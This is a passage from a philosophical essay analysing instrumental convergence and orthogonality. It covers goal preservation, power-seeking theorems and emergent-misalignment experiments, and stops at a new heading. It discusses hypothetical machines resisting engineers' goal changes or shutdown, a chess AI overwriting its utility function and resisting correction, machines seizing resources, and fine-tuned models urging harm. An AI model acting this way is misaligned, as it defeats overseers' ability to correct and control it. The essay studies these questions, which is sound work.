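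None of this counts against Ronya, who gives up her goal of eating cake outright and so never holds it while refusing the means. Marian keeps her end for the rest of the day while refusing something she knows is necessary for it. The wide-scope requirement permits Ronya's choice but not Marian's. So Southan and colleagues appear to be right about agents that drop their goals but wrong about agents that knowingly let them lapse.

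A machine could be in Marian's position. Suppose engineers tell it on Monday that they will give it a new goal on Friday. If it keeps its old goal all week, believes it will achieve that goal only if it stops them, and doesn't try to stop them, it is instrumentally incoherent. But it could become coherent by dropping the old goal on Monday, and the requirement doesn't favour resisting the engineers over doing that.

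The verdict on Marian also depends on exactly what she wants. Someone may want a large dinner tonight only if he is still hungry then, and if a snack takes away his appetite, he hasn't lost anything he wanted. Likewise, if Marian wants a blue wall only as long as she still cares about it, she doesn't lose anything she wanted when she loses the goal, and pressing the button is not a means to her end.

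### Two ways of valuing the future

The dispute becomes more exact if we ask how an agent scores a possible future in which its goal changes. Let *u*₁ be the goal it has today, *u*ₜ the goal it will have on day *t*, and *x*ₜ what happens on that day. Over ten days, it could score the future by the goal it has now:

*u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₁(*x*₂) + … + *u*₁(*x*₁₀)

Or it could score each day by the goal it will have on that day:

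*u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *u*₁₀(*x*₁₀)

Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day and its goal gives it one point for each. If it keeps the goal for ten days, it will make 100 paperclips. If it drops the goal after day one, it will make ten in all. It might also replace the goal with one that awards 20 points a day whatever happens.

| After day one, the machine | Paperclips | Points by its present goal | Points by the goal it has each day |
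|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| drops it and has no goal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| adopts the easy goal | 10 | 10 | 190 |

If the machine scores the future by its present goal, it will keep that goal, because both alternatives lead to 90 fewer paperclips. If it scores each day by that day's goal, it will adopt the easy goal, assuming the points are comparable. It will not prefer to have no goal, since days without a goal earn no points.

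The timing argument doesn't quite match either way of scoring. Southan and colleagues ask only whether the agent ever fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time, and all three rows are equally good by that test. The machine that drops its goal forgoes 90 points, but it never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. That may be a fair result if the test is about whether the agent breaks a requirement. But because the test rates all three rows equally, predicting which one a machine will choose requires something else.

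A machine that values the future by its present goal may still give up that goal, even when nobody makes threats. Suppose the machine is impatient and gives each day half the weight of the day before. Keeping its goal is then worth about 20 points today, against 10 for dropping it. If someone offers it 15 extra paperclips on day one in return for dropping the goal afterwards, it will accept, because accepting is worth 25 points. A patient machine would refuse, because it would be giving up 100 points for 25. How strongly a machine protects its goal therefore depends on how much it cares about the distant future, as well as on how it scores that future.

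### Formal results on self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies mathematically which agents would change their own goals. In one of its models, each action both affects the world and selects the utility function the agent will use at the next step. The agent can choose any available utility function at any time, including its current one. This greatly exaggerates what a real machine could do, but it makes the result more reassuring if the agent still keeps its goal.

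They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that doesn't foresee the consequences may change its goal by mistake. In the paperclip example, it would expect to keep making ten paperclips a day whatever goal it adopted, so it would see no loss in switching. An agent that foresees the consequences but judges them by its later goals has a motive to pick a goal that is easy to achieve.

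In one example from the literature, an AI plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for winning. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type in a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. After that, it only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. So an agent that readily gives up the goal its designers chose may strongly resist any change to the replacement. A machine without a fixed goal may therefore be much harder to correct than engineers hoped.

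If the chess program foresaw the effects of the command and judged them by its original goal, it would normally not type the command, because it would expect to win fewer games afterwards. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind won't make harmful changes to itself, even if its utility function doesn't penalize self-modification. They consider the lack of a penalty an advantage because some modifications are useful, such as rewriting the agent's code so that it runs faster but behaves in essentially the same way.

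Bill Hibbard had reached a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent also judges changes by its present utility function, and it modifies itself only if doing so would strictly increase the expected value. Hibbard justifies this rule by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. The rule breaks ties in favour of the existing goal, which is a sensible design choice but not one that rationality requires. Everitt and colleagues say Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas for their agents essentially every optimal policy does so.

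These results concern idealised agents whose designers have written down their utility functions. They show that the standard argument is valid for agents built in a certain way, but not that intelligence alone makes an agent work that way. A machine could be very good at predicting the results of its actions and still judge each day's results by whatever goal it has that day, in which case it would use its skill to find and adopt the easiest goal available.

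### What would close the gap

Preserving a goal helps an agent achieve it, but this alone doesn't show that a skilled planner will preserve its goals. A defender of that claim could try to add the missing premise, using a norm of rationality, an account of what it is to have a goal, or a fact about how a particular system works.

The norm would have to apply over time. Andreou (2023) discusses Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it, like a man who never finishes baking his cake because he keeps stopping to listen to the radio. If this is possible, Southan and colleagues can't show that an agent is rational by checking one moment at a time. But the man keeps his end of baking a cake throughout the afternoon, while Ronya gives hers up. The norm would apply to her only if it required people to keep their ends, and it is hard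 to believe that everyone who changes career or stops wanting revenge is irrational. A more reasonable norm would forbid people to change their ends without a good reason. That norm is about the choice of ends, however, so it belongs to ends-rationality, which defenders of instrumental convergence wanted to do without.

This is also the one option that brings in metaethics. If the norm is supposed to bind agents regardless of what they want, a thorough error theorist will reject it for the same reason she rejects the instrumental requirement, so an argument that relies on it is not premise-neutral. Even those who accept the norm can't predict what an agent will do from it alone, because agents can violate norms.

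An account of what it is to have a goal would avoid this problem. Some critics of the timing argument think an agent that would give up a goal without resistance doesn't really have that goal. If an employee tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but she has no inclination to make sure it gets finished, she has misdescribed herself. On this view, having a goal includes being disposed to protect it, at least when the threat is obvious. The view belongs to the philosophy of mind and action, and realists and error theorists can both accept it.

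This account makes goal preservation true by definition, so nobody could know that a machine had the goal of making paperclips, in this sense, without already knowing whether it would protect that goal. Häggström's answer to Lindenfors, that a machine which switched to a worthier goal was never a paperclip maximiser, has much the same drawback. The account also implies that Marian isn't irrational, since ignoring the button shows that she doesn't really have the goal of painting the wall. And it leaves out systems that are plainly good at pursuing something. A chess program, for example, can look for the best move in this game without any tendency to protect its programming for the next one.

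Treating goal preservation as a fact about how a system works is the most modest of the three options and the most useful for forecasting. A machine will usually protect its goal if it plans by scoring whole futures with its present utility function, foresees what changing that function would do, and cares enough about the future. People can accept this whatever they think about moral facts, because in principle they can check it by examining how the machine plans. They don't need to decide whether the machine is right to protect its goal, or whether it would be irrational not to.

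But then we can't expect an agent to preserve its goals just because it is intelligent. Bostrom is describing an agent that wants to realise its *present* final goals in the future, so he already assumes one of the two ways of scoring. He may be right that most advanced machines will work like this, and Gallow finds some bias towards preserving desires even in an agent whose desires are unknown. Developers also have a commercial reason to build such machines, since a customer who gives a machine a month's work doesn't want it to switch to an easier task on the second day. But they also have a strong reason not to, because they may need to change the machine's goal themselves.

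## From having a goal to having reason to gain resources

Bostrom expects nearly every machine that keeps its goal to seek resources for pursuing it. He writes that even an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have a convergent instrumental reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. This is plausible because energy is useful for almost everything and a machine with more than it needs could trade the surplus, but concluding that agents with almost any goal share this reason requires several assumptions.

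Arguments of this form are older than the worry about AI, and philosophers have mostly used them to reach cheerful conclusions. On a common interpretation, Kant argued that people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. John Rawls held that reasonable people would want certain "primary goods" whatever their conception of a good life. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), contrasts these arguments with Bostrom's pessimistic one, which he reconstructs as follows:

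1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acting to acquire extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.
3. So almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin grants the first premise, which most philosophers accept. A woman who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up her umbrella, unless it is full of holes. The second premise also sounds right, but he thinks nobody should accept such an alarming conclusion without first explaining what it means for an act to promote a goal.

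### Promotion as raising a probability

On the obvious account, an act promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it. Bostrom seems to have this in mind when he writes of things that would increase the chances of an agent's goal being realised. But "more likely" implies a comparison with some baseline, and philosophers disagree about what the baseline is.

Suppose a machine will achieve its goal with probability 0.3 if it does nothing, 0.6 if it seizes resources and 0.8 if it cooperates with people. In *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, Sharadin and Dellsén discuss several proposed baselines for judging whether an act promotes a goal. Mark Schroeder compares the act with doing nothing, and Finlay compares it with not doing that act. Eden Lin compares the probability of achieving the goal before and after the act.

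| Baseline | Probability on that baseline | Does seizing resources (0.6) promote the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.3 | Yes |
| Not seizing, if the machine would then certainly cooperate | 0.8 | No |
| Not seizing, if it would then be equally likely to cooperate or do nothing | 0.55 | Yes |
| Beforehand, if it was 70% likely to cooperate, 20% to seize and 10% to do nothing | 0.71 | No |

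The consequences of each act are the same in every row, yet the verdict on seizing resources changes.

Each baseline also gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it doesn't count as doing so if the baseline is doing nothing, because it can't make the goal more likely than it already is on that baseline. Finlay's baseline fails in the case of Debbie, who will get what she wants if she presses button A or B, but not C. She presses A, and would otherwise have pressed B. Pressing A guarantees her success, but on Finlay's baseline it doesn't promote her goal, because she would have succeeded anyway.

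The case of Bertie, who wants to finish a marathon, is a problem for Lin's baseline. Bertie is 88 per cent likely to train regularly, 10 per cent likely to train sporadically and 2 per cent likely not to train. His chance of finishing is 95 per cent if he trains regularly, 20 per cent if he trains sporadically and 0.1 per cent if he doesn't train, so before he starts, his overall chance is about 85.6 per cent. Because sporadic training would lower that to 20 per cent, Lin's baseline implies that it does not promote his goal, even though it would make him 200 times as likely to finish as not training.

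Sharadin and Dellsén conclude that promotion is always a comparison between two acts. Doing A *rather than B* promotes goal G if and only if

pr(G | the agent does A) > pr(G | the agent does B)

Training sporadically promotes Bertie's goal compared with not training at all, but not compared with training regularly. Likewise, seizing resources promotes the machine's goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with cooperating.

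### Whether comparison makes the argument harmless

Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion is no longer alarming once we specify what acquiring resources is being compared with. Eating people rather than eating poison would promote almost any goal a man called Brett might have, but nobody need fear Brett unless those are his only options. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if the machine has no other options. People could prevent such a choice by guaranteeing every agent a moderate income. Sharadin denies the more worrying claim that acquiring extreme rather than *moderate* resources would promote almost any goal. A dollar is as good as a million for buying a stick of gum, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would fail by acquiring too much.

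He is right that it isn't enough for seizing resources to beat inaction. But an agent that compares all its options will be dangerous whenever seizing resources beats the best alternative, however many alternatives there are. If cooperation succeeded with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the machine would have reason to seize resources rather than do anything else on the list. So the comparative account does not refute the argument, but it does mean that Bostrom's defender must show that seizing resources would usually beat everything else a machine could do.

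The gum example is also open to doubt, because trying to get resources can be risky. A machine might use a million dollars to guard against the shop being shut, raising its chance of getting the gum from 0.999 to 0.9999. But if trying to get the money carried even a 1 per cent risk that someone would switch the machine off first, the attempt would lower its chance to about 0.99. Sharadin makes a similar point about goals for which more resources would always be useful. Having the resources may be better than not having them, but pursuing them is difficult and can fail disastrously. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, likewise thinks we may need to separate the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal from the inference that agents are likely to pursue them.

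### Promotion as improving the fit

Bostrom's pi example raises another problem for the probability account. A machine whose goal is to calculate all the decimals of pi can never succeed. Its probability of success is zero whatever it does, so on this account nothing can promote its goal. It seems more natural to say that each new digit brings the world a little closer to that goal.

On the simplest version of the fit account, an act promotes a goal if the world in which the agent does it fits the goal better than the world did before. For example, a world in which a machine has counted 99 per cent of the grains of sand on a beach fits the goal of counting them all better than a world in which it has counted half. Sharadin argues that acquiring resources usually won't pass this test. If a man with a million dollars wants gum, an extra dollar does not make the world any more like the one he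 wants. Similarly, getting more resources does not in itself improve the fit unless the machine's goal is about having resources.

But this argument would also rule out reasons that people plainly have. As Sharadin and Dellsén point out, if someone wants $100, getting a ticket for a $100 lottery promotes her desire without satisfying it. If only fit counts, a ticket that turns out to lose did not promote her desire at all. Similarly, bakers have reason to buy flour even though flour does not resemble a cake. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of the fit account usually combine it with probability. He and Dellsén do so by comparing *expected* fit, which is the fit of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

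Suppose a machine that wants to count the whole beach can cooperate and certainly count 60 per cent of it. Or it can seize equipment, with an even chance of counting everything and an even chance that people stop it at 10 per cent. If we measure fit by the share counted, the expected fits are:

- Cooperate: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- Seize equipment: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

Seizing equipment rather than cooperating promotes the goal on the probability account, because it raises the chance of a complete count from zero to a half, but not on the expected-fit account. If the chance of getting away with the equipment were 0.7, seizing it would have an expected fit of 0.73, and both accounts would favour it. So expected fit can support the worrying conclusion, but only with facts about what would happen, and a claim about "almost any goal" does not include those facts.

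### Why "almost any goal" needs a measure

Sharadin says that even if every open-ended goal gave a machine reason to seize resources, Bostrom would still have to show that most of the goals superintelligent agents might have are open-ended. But there are infinitely many possible goals, so "most" has no clear meaning until someone decides how to weight them.

The goals of making exactly one paperclip, exactly two, exactly three and so on can be weighted in different ways. If the goals up to a trillion share the weight equally, 99.9 per cent of it falls on goals that require more than a billion paperclips. If each goal instead gets half the weight of the one before, starting with a half for one paperclip, only about 0.1 per cent falls on goals that require more than ten. The orthogonality thesis doesn't determine which weighting to use, because it is only the claim that these goals are possible.

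Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, shows that counting the goals on each side won't help. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. He therefore introduces a probability distribution over desires. For a superintelligent agent he calls Sia, he represents each possible set of desires by assigning every possible world a number for how well it satisfies her. He then samples the numbers under three conditions:

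- We expect every world to satisfy her equally well.
- For each world, she is as likely to be more satisfied than we expect by a given amount as to be less satisfied by that amount.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow also assumes that Sia maximises expected utility and that she may care about her acts themselves as well as their consequences. For example, a machine calculating pi might prefer not to pause and turn people into computer parts, even if doing so would yield more digits later.

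### The biases Gallow finds

If we know nothing about Sia's desires and she chooses once between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. For example, if her only options are to seize all the world's energy or to leave it alone, the chance that she will seize it is a half.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she can be more likely to choose some than others. If Gallow also assumes that the numbers for all the worlds come from the same bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one world for certain could be very good or very bad for her. An act that could lead to any of a hundred worlds is worth an average of a hundred numbers, which will probably be middling, and a middling act is rarely the best of several. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about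 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that with three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. He explains them with a game in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the same paper. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and she must take one, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance she will wait on the first day. She is biased towards acts that leave more choices for later.

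Her bias towards keeping her desires works in much the same way. Suppose that if she changes them, she will certainly choose A over B afterwards, but if she keeps them, she can choose whichever she now prefers. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two. If we sample how strongly she desires each of these three worlds in the same way, there is a two-thirds chance that she will keep her desires.

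Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He describes a case where a bias towards having more choices later does not favour survival. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow adds that being more likely to do one thing than another does not make her likely to do it. People asked to name a number up to a billion may be more likely to name 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will name either.

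A reader of Gallow's draft objected that most agents with random desires would improve their technology or gather resources early on, because this would give them more control later. Gallow replied that there are two competing biases, since more plans may begin with such a step but its results are also less predictable, and that he had no idea which was stronger. The reader answered that Gallow was comparing the wrong things. Even if any two particular plans are equally likely to suit Sia, almost all the plans that would be best for her under some set of desires could begin by improving her technology.

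The reader then suggested a case meant to avoid both biases, in which better technology gives Sia no extra choices but lets each action change the world by 0.1 units instead of 0.01. Whether she would want this technology depends on Gallow's third condition, that her liking for each state is independent of her liking for every other. If she wants some quantity to be as large as possible, bigger steps take her further towards that goal. But if the condition holds, bigger steps only take her to different states, which are no more likely to please her. The condition therefore excludes most of the goals that make resources useful. It is also implausible for a real machine, since one that would be delighted with 1,000 paperclips would presumably be nearly as pleased with 999. Gallow says that his decision theory is standard, and that critics should object instead to how he assigns probabilities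 to desires.

### Tarsney's results about power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the condition that the utility an agent assigns to each outcome is independent of the utilities it assigns to the others. He still assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but requires only that the distribution over goals treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities and gives zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. He also assumes that agents are certain their goals won't change, which sets aside Southan and colleagues' doubt about whether rationality requires this.

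Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it could bring about. He gives four ways one position can offer more power than another, and works out which of the two an agent with random goals would choose.

| What the more powerful position offers | How often the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More often than not |
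| Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Almost always |
| A wider range of lotteries, possibly over different outcomes | At least half the time |
| A wider range, with room to adjust in any direction, possibly over different outcomes | More often than not |

If an agent has room to adjust the probabilities of outcomes in any direction, it can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, it can do better than the less powerful position allows.

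Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can bring about much the same future as if it had died, simply by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as death, and usually more. Free information never takes lotteries away, because an agent can ignore it. Money and energy may let an agent adjust in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so these comparisons will rarely apply exactly.

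He also proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes can either rule one out, leaving equal chances of the other three, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If it assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, against 5/6 for the other option. If it assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, ruling out a bad outcome gives it 1/3, while raising the probability of the good one gives it 1/2. A probability distribution over goals could make nearly all agents like the first or nearly all like the second, while still treating the four outcomes alike. So we can't say which kind of control most agents want without knowing more about their goals.

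Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no expected utility maximiser could do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, but how much an agent will risk for it depends on what the agent already has. Suppose such power is worth 0.95 to an agent and a failed bid is worth 0. If the agent expects 0.6 without making a bid, it will try if its chance of success is above about 63 per cent. If it already expects 0.9, the chance must be above about 95 per cent. Tarsney thinks his results will be relatively uninformative if future AI agents live among many others and pursuing power has significant drawbacks.

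### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Gallow's and Tarsney's theorems don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of goals. Gallow's agents can care about how an outcome comes about, whereas Tarsney's care only about which outcome occurs.

Suppose a machine chooses between a position that leads only to X and one that lets it choose X or Y. If it never values X and Y equally, Tarsney's assumptions imply that it prefers Y half the time and takes the position with both options. The other half of the time, it prefers X, which it can get from either position, so it picks one at random. It therefore takes the position with more options 75 per cent of the time. Gallow treats X reached from one position as a different world from X reached from the other. If we sample how much the machine values each of the three possible worlds in the same way, the position with more options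 has a two-in-three chance of containing the best one, so the machine takes it about 67 per cent of the time.

Both therefore find a bias towards having options, but only Tarsney gets near-certainty, and only in his most demanding comparison. He accepts that this result would fail if agents could dislike power-seeking in itself. He thinks the weaker biases might remain, because an agent with random goals is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Tarsney's comparisons also don't apply to Gallow's game of roulette. Playing gives Sia more choices later but removes the certainty of staying safe, so neither playing nor declining offers everything the other does.

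Tarsney's assumption suits a paperclip maximiser, whose goal concerns how many paperclips exist, not how they came to exist. But we would already have to know something about a machine's goals to know that they are of this kind. Gallow's assumption requires less of this knowledge, but he assumes independence in its place, which makes goals as orderly as a paperclip maximiser's almost impossible. Neither claims that developers will produce machines with randomly sampled goals, and training a machine for a task is not much like random sampling.

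### What a realist and an anti-realist can share

The step from having a goal to having reason to gain resources relies on a theory of reasons, a decision rule, a measure over goals and facts about the situation. Only the theory of reasons is directly metaethical. A thorough error theorist and a realist with a value-based theory of reasons will both reject Sharadin's first premise. But both can accept a claim about promotion, since it concerns only probabilities or how closely the world matches a goal. They can therefore debate whether seizing resources promotes most goals without agreeing on whether that gives a machine a reason to seize them.

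They can also share the decision rule, provided that "this machine maximises expected utility" describes how the machine chooses and not how it ought to choose. The description may be wrong, and Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must fit it. Even if a machine would do best by seizing resources, it is a further prediction that it will seize them.

Metaethical views can affect how ignorant someone is about a machine's goals, so a measure over goals that is meant to express ignorance may not be neutral. Suppose a realist gives a 20 per cent chance to the view that moral knowledge would make any sufficiently intelligent machine good, and assumes that a good machine would not seize resources. If machines with random goals would seize them 60 per cent of the time, her overall estimate should be 48 per cent. An error theorist who accepts the same theorems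 will keep the estimate at 60 per cent. The realist can accept every step of Gallow's or Tarsney's proofs and still refuse to treat all outcomes alike when she estimates what a superintelligence will want.

Facts about the situation are the easiest to agree on, and they often determine the conclusion. Nobody needs a view about moral truth to find out whether a machine that cooperates with people would succeed with probability 0.8 or 0.5. People can also change that probability, unlike the truth about morality, for example by helping machines achieve more of their goals when they cooperate.

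## Restating the claims as predictions about behaviour

Talk of reasons has caused problems at nearly every step, so someone who worries about superintelligence could drop the words "rational" and "reason" and discuss only what systems can do and what they will do. Seismologists estimate earthquake risk without attributing reasons to faults.

To do that, she needs a definition of intelligence based only on performance. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) offers one exact enough to write as a formula.

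### Legg and Hutter's measure

Informally, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one, but if the coins turn out to be biased, a good player notices and changes her guess. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward.

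The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the coin game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30. The coin game then has a weight of about one thousandth and chess about one billionth. A machine that plays perfect chess and earns nothing elsewhere scores about one billionth. A machine that earns half the possible reward in the coin game and nothing elsewhere scores about one two-thousandth, which is half a million times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. AIXI, the ideal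 agent in Armstrong's argument, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because K is not computable.

The formula does not measure whether a goal is worth having. One environment might reward an agent for keeping a hospital open, and another, otherwise identical, might reward it for closing the hospital. The programs for the two environments differ by a few bits at most, so the environments have nearly equal weight, and an agent that does well in both gets credit for both. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and count understanding, emotion and consciousness only so far as these measurably affect performance. Moral insight would raise an agent's score only where it earned reward.

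The formula also leaves out how a system gets its goals. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret what happens and reward the agent, but for convenience they make this part of the environment. A paperclip maximiser that ignored rewards would therefore score badly, however many paperclips it could make. Stating Bostrom's thesis in these terms requires replacing the reward with a score for how well the results fit a goal G. Each goal then has its own scale, and the thesis becomes the claim that, for more or less any G, some agent could score near the top of G's scale.

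Two agents with the same score can behave very differently. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. One agent could help people there and another could hurt them, and both would get the same score. Much of what people want to know about a powerful machine is what it will do when nobody is rewarding it.

The formula doesn't get rid of rationality altogether, either. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They say this preference is generally considered rational. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Saying yes wins the note, so by the thirteenth round an intelligent player will say yes again. Unknown to her, the man will shoot anyone who says yes in that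 round. Someone who missed the pattern might say no and live, but Legg and Hutter still count yes as the more intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. This standard concerns how to form expectations, not what to value, and a thorough error theorist can use the formula if she treats the weights as a stipulation.

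### The two theses in the new vocabulary

Bostrom's claims can be rewritten one at a time.

| Bostrom's claim | The claim about behaviour | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal | For more or less any outcome, there could be a system that is extremely good at bringing it about | An argument about possible designs |
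| Certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals | Systems that had these things would bring about a wide range of outcomes more often | Facts about the world, and a way of weighting outcomes |
| A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons | A more capable system predicts more accurately which acts would bring an outcome about | The definition of capability |
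| It therefore acts in ways that serve its goals | It chooses those acts more often | Evidence about design and training |
| An agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals | A system will tend to prevent changes to what it works towards | Evidence about design and training |
| In many situations, an agent has a reason to acquire unlimited resources | In many situations, a system will tend to acquire as much as it can | Evidence about design and training |

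The orthogonality thesis hardly changes, since it was always about what could exist. The instrumental convergence thesis changes a great deal, because "has a reason to" becomes "will tend to" in its claims about protecting goals and acquiring resources. A machine can have a reason to do something and not do it, so the original claims could be true of a machine that never did anything alarming, but the restated claims are false if the machine never behaves as predicted.

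Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows that the new claim needs an assumption about how the agent is designed. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, for a small reward, or climb, for none. From the top it slides down and gets sixteen times the reward for resting. One agent chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward on the next turn, and a second chooses the action it expects to bring the most over the next two turns. Both act at random a tenth of the time. Once they have learned how the slide works, the first agent rests on about 95 per cent of its turns at the bottom, and the second climbs on about 95 per cent. Climbing would bring either agent more reward, so on many theories both have the same reason to climb, but they behave differently because they were designed to look different numbers of turns ahead.

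Bostrom could answer that the second agent is more intelligent, and that a superintelligence would look much further ahead. On Legg and Hutter's measure this is true by definition, because an agent can't score very high without doing what earns reward in most simple environments. But then a forecaster can't call a machine highly intelligent just because it predicts well or passes difficult exams. She has to show that it uses its predictions as a high-scoring agent would, and that it keeps pursuing a goal just as persistently when the rewards stop. She can find this out only by examining how it was built and trained, or by watching what it does.

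Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Even if nobody knows its goal in detail, it will probably have the instrumental reasons that most agents share. When this third prediction is restated as a claim about the machine's tendencies, it requires much the same information about where the machine came from as the other two, although it is attractive because it seems to require so little.

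### Possible, likely and unrelated

Bostrom's first thesis does not imply that we can infer nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence, or that bad goals are likely. The word "orthogonal" may lead readers to think he has shown one or the other. Statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated", which suggests the first reading.

Suppose developers build 500 weak systems and 500 strong ones, and 50 of the weak systems and 5 of the strong ones have dangerous goals. Strong systems with dangerous goals are clearly possible, and the 1 per cent chance that any given strong system is one of them may be high enough to justify great caution. But strength and safety are related, since a weak system is ten times as likely to be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis would be just as true if 5 of the weak systems and 50 of the strong ones had dangerous goals.

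Someone who thinks bad goals are possible but improbable is making a claim about training, developers' intentions and how often things go wrong. The claim could be wrong, but a critic needs evidence about those same things to show it.

### Narrow training and broad effects

Language models provide some evidence. Developers can fine-tune a trained model by training it further, usually briefly, on a particular kind of example. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it in other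 models, for example by training them on incorrect advice.

The training data need not look harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

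These results fit badly with the picture of a graph on which a developer can pick any point, because a developer who sets out to change only how a model writes code may find that she has also changed its advice about electricity. But the experiments showed one kind of conduct changing with another, rather than conduct changing with ability. According to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), some studies of emergent misalignment report that scores on certain standard capability tests did not fall much. If so, the models were roughly as capable when they behaved badly after fine-tuning as when they behaved decently before it, which the orthogonality thesis would allow. The experiments therefore count against the idea that developers can choose each of a model's aims separately, but only weakly, if at all, against the idea that a capable model can have bad aims.

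A model's abilities may also affect how it responds to the training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised for coding.

One explanation for the broad effects is that the model has learned to imitate whole characters, and fine-tuning makes it more like a bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o called the "toxic persona". Among GPT-4o's training documents, quotations from morally questionable characters activated this pattern most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar patterns in four openly available models. By strengthening single patterns, they produced misalignment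 rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models, and they could also bring misaligned models back to nearly normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

A villain who sabotages other people's code probably also gives cruel advice, so a model that learns from stories may acquire both traits at once. This explanation is closest to Bostrom's second way of predicting behaviour, inheritance, although he had digital copies of human brains in mind. If it is right, forecasters can learn something about which aims go together by studying what people have written.

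### How firm the findings are

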